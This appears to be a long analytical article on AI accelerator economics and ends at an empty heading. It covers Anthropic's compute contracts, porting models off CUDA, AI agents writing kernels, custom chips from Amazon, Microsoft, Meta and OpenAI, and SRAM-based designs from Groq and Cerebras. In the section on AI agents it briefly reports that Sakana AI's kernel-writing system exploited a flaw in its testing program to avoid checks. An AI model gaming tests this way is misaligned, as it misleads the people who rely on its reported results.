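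The Google Cloud figure was a minimum, which Anthropic raised to $121.3 billion in an amended filing a week later (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If Anthropic uses less than that, it must pay Google the difference.

The last figure is an estimate for TPU capacity to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. The final amount depends on prices and on how much capacity arrives, and Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of obligations. Google is one of several suppliers of this capacity (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*), so not all of the money would go to Google.

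| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | $161.2 billion | Five-year equipment leases |
| Google Cloud | TPUs, possibly others | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 |
| Google and others | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 |
| Amazon | Mainly Trainium | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, but either side can leave early |
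| Microsoft | Mainly Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | To June 2033 |

The Broadcom leases and the Google Cloud minimum total $282.5 billion, a little under a third of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. That share is approximate because the two figures come from filings a week apart, and Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) warns that some of the filing's measures overlap.

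Anthropic is also one of the largest users of Nvidia's chips. Rijo puts its deals for capacity that runs on them at up to about $206 billion. The biggest is with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Once all the capacity is running, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than the average of $34 billion a year that it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft together. But after the first few months of 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

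SpaceXAI can risk such a short contract because, as Huang argues, the owner of an Nvidia GPU can rent it to almost anyone. Broadcom, by contrast, leases its TPU systems to Anthropic for five years, and few other companies could take them over at short notice. Lenders seem to have taken this into account. Epoch AI traced roughly $35 billion of debt raised to buy TPU systems for Anthropic, and Broadcom has agreed to support much of it, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying.

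### "A unique instance, not a trend"

In April Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang why Anthropic had just ordered several gigawatts of TPUs if Nvidia's chips were the cheapest to run. Huang replied that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and that the growth of both TPUs and Trainium was "100% Anthropic".

Taken literally, this was wrong when Huang said it, because Google trains and serves its own Gemini models on TPUs. He presumably meant outside customers, and there he had a point. OpenAI had ordered chips from AMD and was designing its own, but it still relied overwhelmingly on Nvidia.

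Since then, Oracle has decided to offer TPUs and OpenAI reportedly plans to buy them. Google says it has more than 100 significant TPU customers, so Anthropic is no longer the only one, and may never have been.

Measured in dollars, Huang's claim has held up better. Meta's deal was reportedly worth several billion dollars in total, while Anthropic's minimum with Google Cloud averages $16.5 billion a year. Nobody has disclosed an outside commitment to Trainium or TPUs on the scale of Anthropic's. When Anthropic needed more capacity between May and October 2026, it signed up for as much as $120.5 billion of Nvidia's chips at SpaceXAI.

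Analysts interviewed by Business Insider after the filing mostly expected the practice to spread only among the largest companies, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (2026). Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy said that switching chips was still difficult, especially for training, and that only the biggest AI companies could afford the work. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson thought that OpenAI and other large companies might well be doing the same, but that it might not be worth the effort for smaller ones.

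That would still be a serious problem for Nvidia, since a few large companies buy so much of the world's computing power. Moorhead expects it to affect Nvidia's prices, because a customer that can move work among four platforms has much more bargaining power. Brad Gastwirth of Circular Technology saw little threat in the short term, arguing that a wider choice of chips doesn't remove Nvidia's lead in performance, networking and software.

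### What the investments by Google and Amazon explain

Huang attributes Anthropic's choice of chips to the early investments by Google and Amazon. He told Patel he had assumed AI labs could raise money from venture capitalists like other start-ups, and had not understood that no venture fund would put $5–10 billion into a lab.

The dates are consistent with Huang's explanation. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion in 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, when Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business its main training partner. Google had also invested by then.

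More recent agreements link investment to chips even more directly. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain computing contracts. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and will provide up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a milestone for computing capacity. If Anthropic drew the full amounts, Google's $30 billion would equal about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google Cloud, and Amazon's $20 billion would equal 18% of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon.

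Broadcom's financing is tied entirely to its chips. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can use the notes only to pay rent on the equipment. The 9% interest is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.09 billion in a year. At that rate, the financing gives Anthropic more time to pay but is hardly a subsidy.

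Nvidia has since used the same approach. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic signed its contract for Microsoft's cloud the same month.

All this makes Anthropic's choice of chips weaker evidence that TPUs are cheaper. A company that needs billions of dollars may accept a somewhat worse chip from a supplier that will invest. But investment can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, which is not among the financing partners that Forlini lists. In the filing, Anthropic gives a simpler reason for buying from so many suppliers. It says customers have consistently wanted more than its available computing power could provide, and that it has underestimated its needs in the past.

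Anthropic's next orders will be a better test of whether its suppliers' early investment explains its choice of chips. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and the sale raised about $81.3 billion, according to the analyst Nick Patience, so it now needs suppliers' money much less. If it keeps ordering mostly TPUs and Trainium, early investment will look like a poor explanation.

### What has to change when a model leaves CUDA

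Several layers of software sit between an AI model and the chip it runs on. The layer near the top, which describes the model's mathematics, hardly depends on which chip is used, while the lower layers depend on it almost entirely.

| Layer | Nvidia GPU | TPU | Trainium | Work needed to leave Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | JAX or PyTorch | JAX or PyTorch | Mostly small edits |
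| Compiler | Optional | XLA | Neuron | Fix the sizes of the data in advance |
| Kernels | CUDA or Triton | Pallas | NKI | Rewrite the important ones |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | Through XLA | Through Neuron | Divide the model differently |

**Model code.** A developer writes operations such as matrix multiplication and attention in a framework such as PyTorch or Google's JAX. Most of this code runs on another chip unchanged, but the developer has to remove commands that name Nvidia's hardware and may have to replace functions that the new chip doesn't support. The model's dimensions are harder to change. If its attention heads are too narrow for a TPU's array, widening them means training the model again.

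On a GPU, PyTorch can run a model one operation at a time, calling a prewritten library routine for each. TPUs rely on a compiler called XLA, which turns a long stretch of the program into one plan for the chip. Compiling so much at once lets XLA combine operations and arrange memory well, but it requires the size of every matrix in advance. If a prompt has a new length, XLA has to compile the program again, which can take minutes for a large model.

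Engineers usually avoid this by preparing a few fixed lengths and padding each prompt to the next one. If they prepare lengths of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, padding takes up 2% of the space for a 1,000-token prompt but half for a 1,025-token prompt. They also have to rewrite any step in which a computed result determines what the program does next.

The compiler handles ordinary operations well, but developers write the kernels for the most important ones by hand. A CUDA kernel relies on the GPU to switch to other threads whenever one group is waiting for data, which a TPU can't do. A TPU programmer, using the language Pallas, cuts the data into blocks that suit the chip's large array and arranges for the next block to arrive while the chip works on the current one. The two kernels do the same mathematics but share very little code. Trainium needs a third version, written in Amazon's NKI language.

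TPUs are wired together differently from Nvidia's GPUs, so engineers moving a model from one to the other have to decide again how to split it across chips and which parts to place side by side.

The owner also has to check that the model still gives the same answers. Different chips round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so tiny differences are normal and can make a real error hard to notice. Anthropic described such a case in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Its TPU servers calculated the probabilities of possible next tokens in 16-bit numbers, but the XLA compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes disagreed, and the program then dropped that token. When engineers changed this code in August 2025, they exposed another bug, in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens.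 The method gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model settings, so the bug was very hard to reproduce. The engineers replaced it with an exact method that was slightly slower.

None of this happened on Anthropic's GPUs or Trainium chips. A company that uses three kinds of chip has to find such bugs on each of them, and users notice only that the model has become worse.

### When a port pays for itself

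For a company that rents its chips, leaving Nvidia is worthwhile if

yearly spending on GPUs × share saved > yearly cost of the software work

In the September benchmark, Ironwood produced tokens for 19% less than Nvidia's B200 at one response speed. If that saving held for every model and an engineer cost $1 million a year, a team of four engineers would pay for itself once a company spent more than $21 million a year on GPUs. A start-up that spent $5 million a year would save $950,000, slightly less than the cost of one engineer.

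Anthropic is far above the threshold. It owes Google an average of $16.5 billion a year. At the same 19% saving, that would replace about $20.4 billion a year of spending on GPUs, saving $3.9 billion. Even 200 engineers would cost about a twentieth of that saving.

The 19% figure is skewed in the TPU's favour, because Google's own engineers had tuned the software for that one model. The calculation also leaves out delay. If a port takes six months, the company may fall behind a competitor that stayed on GPUs, and for a frontier lab that could cost more than paying the engineers.

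### How PyTorch came to TPUs

Google built its TPU software around two frameworks, TensorFlow and later JAX, while most researchers outside Google chose PyTorch. Google has tried three ways of bringing PyTorch users to its chips.

The earliest was PyTorch/XLA, which became generally available in 2020. It appeared to run each PyTorch operation immediately, but it actually recorded the operations and sent them to the XLA compiler together when the program reached a stopping point or needed a result. This could be fast, but it often surprised people used to GPUs. Adding a line to print an intermediate value could make a program much slower, because XLA had to stop and compile everything up to that line.

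Google then developed torchax, which translates each PyTorch operation into its JAX equivalent so that the model can use the compiler and kernels that Google's engineers maintain for JAX. In 2025 vLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to serve models, adopted this method for TPUs. The method works well for running a finished model, but a developer looking for a bug may have to understand both PyTorch and JAX.

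TorchTPU, the newest, is meant to make the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device. Operations run when the program reaches them, as on a GPU, and developers can compile code where they want more speed. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working on it with Meta, which created PyTorch and wanted an alternative to Nvidia. Google was still testing it privately in September 2026, when its engineers used it for the benchmark against Blackwell.

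TorchTPU should remove much of the work in the top two layers of the table, but labs will still need good kernels. Google can write kernels for popular open models and give them away, but a lab with a secret architecture has to write its own.

### The portability experiment of 2023

Mince, Thompson, Hooker and colleagues measured the problem in *The Grand Illusion* (2023). They searched public code to find how often developers used each function in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, then selected each framework's 20 most popular functions and a random sample of less popular ones. They ran these on GPUs and TPUs, mostly with the frameworks' own tests, and recorded whether each function worked and how long it took.

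In PyTorch, 92% of the functions worked fully on a GPU but only 57% on a TPU. For JAX, the figures were 98% and 97%. Speed was a bigger problem for PyTorch than failure. About four-fifths of the PyTorch functions that could be compared took more than ten times as long on the TPU, whereas most of the JAX functions ran faster there.

The slowdowns were probably larger than they would have been for a real model, because PyTorch/XLA saves time by compiling many operations together, which it can't do when a test runs only one small function. But the same TPU ran JAX functions well and PyTorch functions badly, so much of the difficulty lay in the software between PyTorch and the chip, which Google could improve without changing the chip itself.

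These results are for the software of 2023, before torchax and TorchTPU, so they are not a reliable guide to how a PyTorch model will run on a TPU today. They do show what Anthropic faced when it chose to support several chips, and why "years of significant investment" is believable.

### Can AI agents do the porting?

AI had already improved quickly at writing kernels during 2025 when Patel told Huang that it should soon be good at it. In February of that year, Ouyang and colleagues published *KernelBench*, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks for which a model has to write a GPU kernel. The best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of them. By December, engineers at Meta had reported in *KernelEvolve* that their agents produced correct kernels for all 250. The agents also wrote 160 basic PyTorch operations for Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and Meta's own chip, in hours instead of weeks.

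A correct kernel can still be slow. In *MultiKernelBench* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested how well models write kernels for GPUs, TPUs and Huawei's chips, and found that they did much worse on platforms with little public code to learn from. This gives CUDA a new advantage, because the models that might replace it now learn from its 20 years of public examples.

Agents can partly make up for this by experimenting. In *AccelOpt* (2025), Zhang and colleagues had agents rewrite Trainium kernels, measure them and keep notes on which changes had helped. The agents raised the kernels' average performance from 49% to 61% of the chip's peak on the original Trainium, and from 45% to 59% on Trainium2. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trying many variations, made an important matrix-multiplication kernel for Gemini 23% faster. That shortened Gemini's training by only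 1%, because the kernel was a small part of the training run.

Anthropic has seen the same progress in its own hiring. Applicants for its performance team used to take a test in which they sped up a program on a simulated accelerator. In January 2026 the company said it had to replace the test because Claude Opus 4.5 had matched the best human result within the two-hour limit.

Automatic checks can also mislead. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced very large speed-ups from AI-written CUDA kernels, then found that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing program and avoided some of the checks.

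Porting involves more than kernels, and OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are much less reliable at the rest of the work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without help in October. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the overall rate was 46%, double the rate in March, but the rate for writing code that serves models was only 25%.

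Serving code has to fit into a large system that handles batching, caches, failures and communication between chips, and a single test can rarely prove that it works. Moving a model to a new chip involves a lot of this code. If a port consisted of 40 serving-code tasks and agents succeeded on a quarter of them, engineers would still have to help with the other 30.

The 25% figure does not measure porting, however. A port is easier to check than most new software because its output can be compared with the old version's. That advantage has limits, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its usual tests missed the TPU bug, which appeared only under certain conditions. The rate has probably also risen since October, given how fast the overall figure was climbing.

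Agents that do half the work would change the decision most for medium-sized companies. In the earlier example, a team of two could replace the team of four, and a company spending only about $10.5 million a year on GPUs could benefit from switching to other chips. Anthropic has already paid for its software, so it would save comparatively little on each port, though it could adopt new chips sooner. Anthropic is also trying to find out how much Claude can help it design its own AI chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*.

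## Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI: chips designed by their buyers

Anthropic is still exploring whether to design a chip, but Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have already done so, with very different results. Amazon had deployed more than a million of its Trainium chips by December 2025, and Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own. Microsoft's first chip was never used for much work, and OpenAI's is only now reaching data centres. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a forecast that shipments of custom chips will grow by about 45% in 2026, compared with 16% for GPUs.

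### How a buyer gets its own chip

The buyer's engineers choose the architecture, including the arithmetic units, the memory and the links between chips. A design partner turns the architecture into a physical layout of transistors and wires and supplies specialised parts, such as networking circuits. The companies then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called "tape-out". The factory nearly always belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes the processors and packages them with high-bandwidth memory.

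OpenAI did the core design of its Jalapeño chip itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom handled the physical implementation and the networking, and the Canadian manufacturer Celestica builds the boards and racks (OpenAI, June 2026).

Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom and its smaller competitor Marvell have about 95% of the design-partner business. Broadcom works for Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Marvell has worked on Amazon's and Microsoft's chips. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $8.4 billion in its first fiscal quarter of 2026, about double that of a year earlier, and the company expects more than $100 billion in 2027. Marvell projects up to $11 billion for 2026. Huang puts the partner's margin at roughly 65% of what the buyer pays.

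Companies that design their own chips still compete with Nvidia for factory capacity. Nvidia has secured about 60% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, and Broadcom has about 15% to share among all its customers. Tom's Hardware considers packaging a tighter limit than making the processors. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Dwarkesh Patel in April that the packaging shortage had eased and that no such bottleneck lasts more than two or three years.

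OpenAI says it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), counts from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and gets about 16 months. After tape-out in November 2025, OpenAI still had to test the first samples, correct the design and prepare for production. Most of the output is due in late 2027, more than three years after the hiring began.

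Nvidia taped out Rubin only a month before OpenAI taped out Jalapeño, and sold $20 billion worth of Rubin in the quarter to October 2026. OpenAI designed its chip about as quickly as anyone could, so Nvidia gained most of its lead in this case after the design was finished.

### Trainium's design and scale

Amazon's chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer it bought in 2015. Like a TPU, a Trainium chip multiplies matrices in large systolic arrays. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, explains that Annapurna designed Trainium around matrix tiles, whereas Nvidia added parts for tiles to a chip built around threads. Trainium has separate circuits for moving tiles between the high-bandwidth memory and the chip. In the SemiAnalysis tests, these circuits reached full memory speed even when moving data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs can't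 do.

Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, has a peak speed of 2.5 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, about twice that of Trainium2. It has 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which it reads at 4.9 terabytes a second. A Blackwell GPU has about twice the 8-bit speed and reads its memory 1.6 times as fast. Amazon makes up for this by connecting 144 chips in its largest server, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack. The two systems have almost the same peak speed, about 360 petaFLOP/s, and Amazon's has 23% more memory bandwidth.

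Amazon promised that Trainium4, due in late 2026 or early 2027, will have three times the 8-bit speed and four times the memory bandwidth of its current chip, Trainium3. Trainium4 will also support Nvidia's NVLink connections, so customers will be able to combine Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in one system. On 1 December 2026 Amazon added Trainium3SR, a version of Trainium3 for faster inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*).

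By October 2025, Anthropic was using about half a million Trainium2 chips at a single campus in Indiana. Amazon has since confirmed an agreement to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. If OpenAI takes it all, Huang's remark that Trainium's growth is "100% Anthropic" will no longer be true.

By the summer of 2026, Amazon's custom chips were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, and that rate was at least doubling each year, according to Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*. The chips accounted for about 15% of revenue at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The figure includes Graviton, an ordinary CPU that Amazon designs, as well as Trainium.

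Trainium has been weaker in research than in serving finished models, because researchers change their models constantly and need a wide range of software functions, many of which Trainium didn't support well. Amazon has rebuilt its software so that PyTorch programs run much as they do on a GPU. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, liked the new version but found several bugs and judged it "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity. Amazon runs automated tests of the software on up to 80,000 processor cores.

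### Is Trainium 40% cheaper?

Huang complained in April that Amazon claims a 40% advantage for Trainium "all the time" without demonstrating it. The 40% could mean a lower cost for the same work, in which case Trainium would do 1.67 times as much work per dollar, or it could mean 40% more work per dollar, which would lower the cost by only 29%.

SemiAnalysis published the first Trainium results on its InferenceX benchmark on 27 November. The test replayed real sessions of AI coding agents on an open model with 744 billion weights, using 4-bit numbers. At every response speed, Trainium3 did more work per dollar than any other accelerator tested except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin.

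According to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026), a Trainium3 chip costs $1.05 an hour to own, and a GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack costs $2.31. At best, Trainium3 did 2.28 times as much work per dollar as the GB300, which makes the same work 56% cheaper. That saving exceeds Amazon's claim on either reading.

Each Trainium3 did only about 4% more work than a GB300, but the GB300 costs 2.2 times as much per hour, so nearly all of Trainium3's advantage over Nvidia came from its lower price. Chen and colleagues also credit the chip's design, with good reason, because a chip with half the GB300's 8-bit speed would not normally keep up with it.

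To match Trainium3 at that point, a GB300 would have to cost about $1.01 an hour. If buying the hardware accounts for four-fifths of the GB300's hourly cost, Nvidia would have to cut the hardware's price by 70%, which would reduce its gross margin from 75% to about 17%. Google's Ironwood had a much smaller lead over the B200, and Nvidia could have closed that gap with an ordinary discount.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which was already shipping in volume when the results came out, is a stronger competitor to Amazon's chip than the GB300. The GB300 also began responding sooner. At peak performance, nine out of ten requests produced their first token within 1.8 seconds on Nvidia's system and 4.5 seconds on Amazon's. As with Google's test, the chip's designers helped. Annapurna's engineers explained the architecture to the testers and checked their experiments.

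The costs are estimates of what the owner pays, so they don't show how much Amazon passes on to customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Trainium and Graviton saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). At the revenue rate reported in the summer, customers would have paid about $6.3 billion for Amazon's chips in a quarter. Without the chips, they would have paid about $8.3 billion, so they saved about 24%. The figure is rough because it uses revenue from an earlier quarter and includes CPUs, but it suggests that Amazon keeps a good part of the cost advantage.

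### Trainium in other companies' data centres

Amazon intends to sell Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027. It prepared for this in December 2025 by moving Annapurna out of AWS into a separate organisation that reports directly to Jassy. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) see a large opportunity for Amazon because other chip suppliers charge high markups.

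Huang argues that companies design such systems for their own use, so other operators can't easily run them. Amazon is testing whether other operators can run its Trainium chips, with trials in data centres it doesn't operate, and plans to sell complete systems instead of individual chips, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026).

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

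OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all aimed their current chips mainly at inference, with quite different balances between calculation and memory:

| | OpenAI Jalapeño | Microsoft Maia 200 | Meta MTIA 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 8 bits, petaFLOP/s | 3.4 | 5 | 6 |
| Peak speed at 4 bits, petaFLOP/s | 13.4 | 10 | 18 |
| High-bandwidth memory, GB | 216 | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 15.4 | 7 | 9.2 |
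| Rated power, watts | 700 | 750 | 1,200 |

The Jalapeño figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The chip has about twice the memory bandwidth of Maia 200 because OpenAI used a newer type of high-bandwidth memory. It needs about 220 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic units busy at 4 bits, by the roofline calculation used earlier, compared with about 470 for a GB300. Jalapeño can therefore work efficiently with smaller batches, which allow faster answers.

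OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the Jalapeño chip with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open models. At full load, Jalapeño processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt of rated chip power. On DeepSeek R1, it processed 19,641 tokens a second per kilowatt, including prompt tokens, compared with 11,781 for Nvidia's GB300. But the GB300 is rated at 1,400 watts, twice as much as Jalapeño, so each Jalapeño chip processed about 17% fewer tokens a second than a GB300 on that model.

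Tokens per watt is still a reasonable measure for OpenAI, which has more trouble finding power for its data centres than money for chips. A company with spare power would care more about the cost per token.

OpenAI's most dramatic comparison is less useful because it uses the fastest speed the GB300 reached in the test, 169 tokens a second per user. Jalapeño produced 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt at that speed, but this ratio exaggerates its advantage, as Huang's 50-fold figure may exaggerate Blackwell's gain over Hopper.

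Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests used single questions with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, which are easier to serve than long agent sessions. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the fairer comparison because it uses the same newer type of memory as Jalapeño. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin and about the same number per dollar.

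Jalapeño did this without speculative decoding, which Nvidia's system used. In this technique, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes less time than writing them one by one. Shan and colleagues say this usually makes tokens three to five times cheaper. Jalapeño could therefore move well ahead of Rubin once OpenAI adds speculative decoding, though Nvidia's software for Rubin was also at an early stage.

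OpenAI made its Jalapeño chip fairly flexible, though it could have designed one for its own models alone. Jalapeño has a systolic array like a TPU's that also handles small matrices without much waste. The same chips do both prefill and decode, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess how much of each it will need. Its engineers even got the 1990s video game *Doom* running on it. The design supports Huang's view that AI changes too quickly for a very narrow chip. Jalapeño gives less support to his defence of CUDA, because AI agents helped OpenAI's engineers get three unfamiliar models running well on it within two months.

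OpenAI currently runs almost none of its work on the chip. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that in August the company expected to have only a limited number of systems in place by the end of 2026. OpenAI didn't design the chip for training, and it says it will keep using Nvidia's accelerators widely for training and inference. Microsoft may become a major user, since The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips.

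### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft has delivered the least relative to what it promised. It reportedly designed its first AI chip, Maia 100, more for image processing than for generative AI, and never used it at scale in its AI services.

Maia 200 was due in mid-2025 and came out in January 2026. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* gives the reported reasons for the delay: OpenAI asked for design changes, the chip proved unstable in simulations, and many of its designers left. If GPUs improve by 48% a year, as assumed earlier, a six-month delay makes a chip 18% slower relative to its competitors.

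Microsoft says its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware already in its data centres, which would make the same work 23% cheaper, but it doesn't name that hardware. It first installed the chip in Iowa, where Maia 200 has run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and some of the work behind Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

In October 2026 Microsoft announced Maia 300, which it plans to introduce in 2027. *Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company said Maia chips would do most of the AI work behind Copilot and its other products. *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Microsoft plans to install enough of them to draw several gigawatts. If each chip accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, three gigawatts would power two million chips. Microsoft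 has never operated its own AI chips at close to that scale, and Maia 200 was about half a year late.

### Meta's MTIA

Meta has been more modest with its own chips. It has installed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips for inference on Facebook and Instagram, and says they are not meant to replace Nvidia's GPUs. It uses Nvidia's GPUs to train its frontier models. In February 2026 it expanded its agreement with Nvidia to cover millions of chips, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars.

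In March Meta announced four more generations of MTIA for use by the end of 2027, with a new chip about every six months. From the first to the last, it plans to raise calculation speed 25-fold and memory bandwidth 4.5-fold, which favours prefill over decode. The fast schedule limits the damage from a bad chip but gives each design little time to earn back its cost.

In August 2026 Shan and colleagues cited Meta's and Microsoft's custom chip programmes as examples that had yet to succeed despite years of work. That seems too harsh on Meta, which has installed many of its chips. They may have meant chips for large language models, where neither company had yet shown much.

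### Cancelled and failed projects

Huang didn't name any of the cancelled custom chips he pointed to in April. The clearest case is Dojo, Tesla's project to train its AI on its own chips. Tesla spent years on it and produced a chip with 354 cores and 50 billion transistors, then disbanded the team in August 2025. Elon Musk said "all paths converged to AI6", a later Tesla chip designed for inference. The lead architect left, as did about 20 engineers, who founded DensityAI. Tesla relies on Nvidia for training.

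Intel designed its Gaudi chips to sell to other companies rather than for its own use, and they show what can happen to a specialised chip without a large user. Gaudi's software wasn't mature enough, and in 2024 Intel cut its shipment target for Gaudi 3 by more than 30%. It is now absorbing the brand into its other accelerator work.

| Project | State in late 2026 | Main work for the chip |
|---|---|---|
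| Google TPU | Deployed at scale | Google's own services and Gemini |
| Amazon Trainium | Deployed at scale | Anthropic's models |
| Meta MTIA | Deployed at scale | Inference on Facebook and Instagram |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Limited | Copilot and OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Limited | ChatGPT and other OpenAI products |
| Microsoft Maia 100 | Never used at scale | Reportedly designed for image processing |
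| Intel Gaudi 3 | Missed its targets | Whatever outside buyers brought |
| Tesla Dojo | Cancelled | Training Tesla's models |

A large, steady workload that the designers understand in advance seems to explain the differences between these companies better than potential volume does. Microsoft needs about as many accelerators as Amazon, yet Amazon is years ahead. Google and Meta had such a workload in their own services, and Amazon got one from Anthropic. Microsoft also had plenty of AI work, but it designed Maia 100 for a different kind of AI work and had to change Maia 200 partway through development.

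Tesla also had a steady workload of its own, so having one isn't enough. Musk's explanation suggests that Tesla couldn't justify a separate training chip once another of its designs might be able to do the same work. Amazon and Google can spread the cost of a design over a million chips or more, but few carmakers could use that many for training.

The successful companies also persisted for years. Google started in 2013 and Amazon bought Annapurna in 2015, but Trainium did not beat a current Nvidia system in a public test until 2026. First-generation chips are rarely competitive, though Jalapeño is an exception. A company needs enough money to accept a poor first chip and enough software engineers to make the second one usable, as Microsoft is now trying to do.

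These eight cases probably make custom chips look more successful than they are, because a company can drop a design before the public hears of it. Huang may well know of more failures than the press has reported.

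## Groq and Cerebras: chips built for fast answers

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, as Nvidia does. Two Californian start-ups, Groq and Cerebras, put the weights on the processor itself, in a faster kind of memory called SRAM. Users get answers several times faster, but the operator needs far more silicon to hold the same model. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders. Cerebras is still independent and has a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion.

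### Why SRAM is fast but holds little

In decode, the speed of a chip's memory limits how fast each user's answer can appear. HBM stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor. It sits in stacks next to the processor, and all its data has to pass through the connections between the stacks and the processor. An SRAM cell usually takes six transistors and is much larger, but manufacturers can put SRAM right beside the arithmetic units, where many small blocks can deliver data at once.

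The latest Groq chip, Groq 3, has 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM and reads it at about 22 terabytes a second. The Groq chip's memory is almost seven times as fast but holds less than a five-hundredth as much. A rack of 256 Groq chips holds 128 GB, less than half as much as one GPU.

Cerebras makes a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer. Its current one, the WSE-3, holds 44 GB. The table shows how many processors it takes just to store the weights:

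| Model | Size | Groq 3 chips | Cerebras wafers | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 billion weights at 8 bits | 31 GB | 62 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion weights at 8 bits | 70 GB | 140 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 1,000 | 12 | 2 |

The trillion-weight model fills four Groq racks with its weights alone, and the KV cache needs space too. A single 128,000-token request to Llama 3 70B has a 42.9 GB cache, which would fill almost an entire Cerebras wafer or 86 Groq chips.

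SRAM also makes batching less important. A Groq rack peaks at 315 petaFLOP/s, according to daily.dev, or about eight operations for each byte its memory delivers. If that speed is for 8-bit numbers, four simultaneous requests are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, compared with about 310 on Google's Ironwood. Beyond four, adding requests hardly lowers the cost per token, while on a GPU the cost keeps falling until the batch reaches hundreds of requests.

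### Groq's fixed schedule

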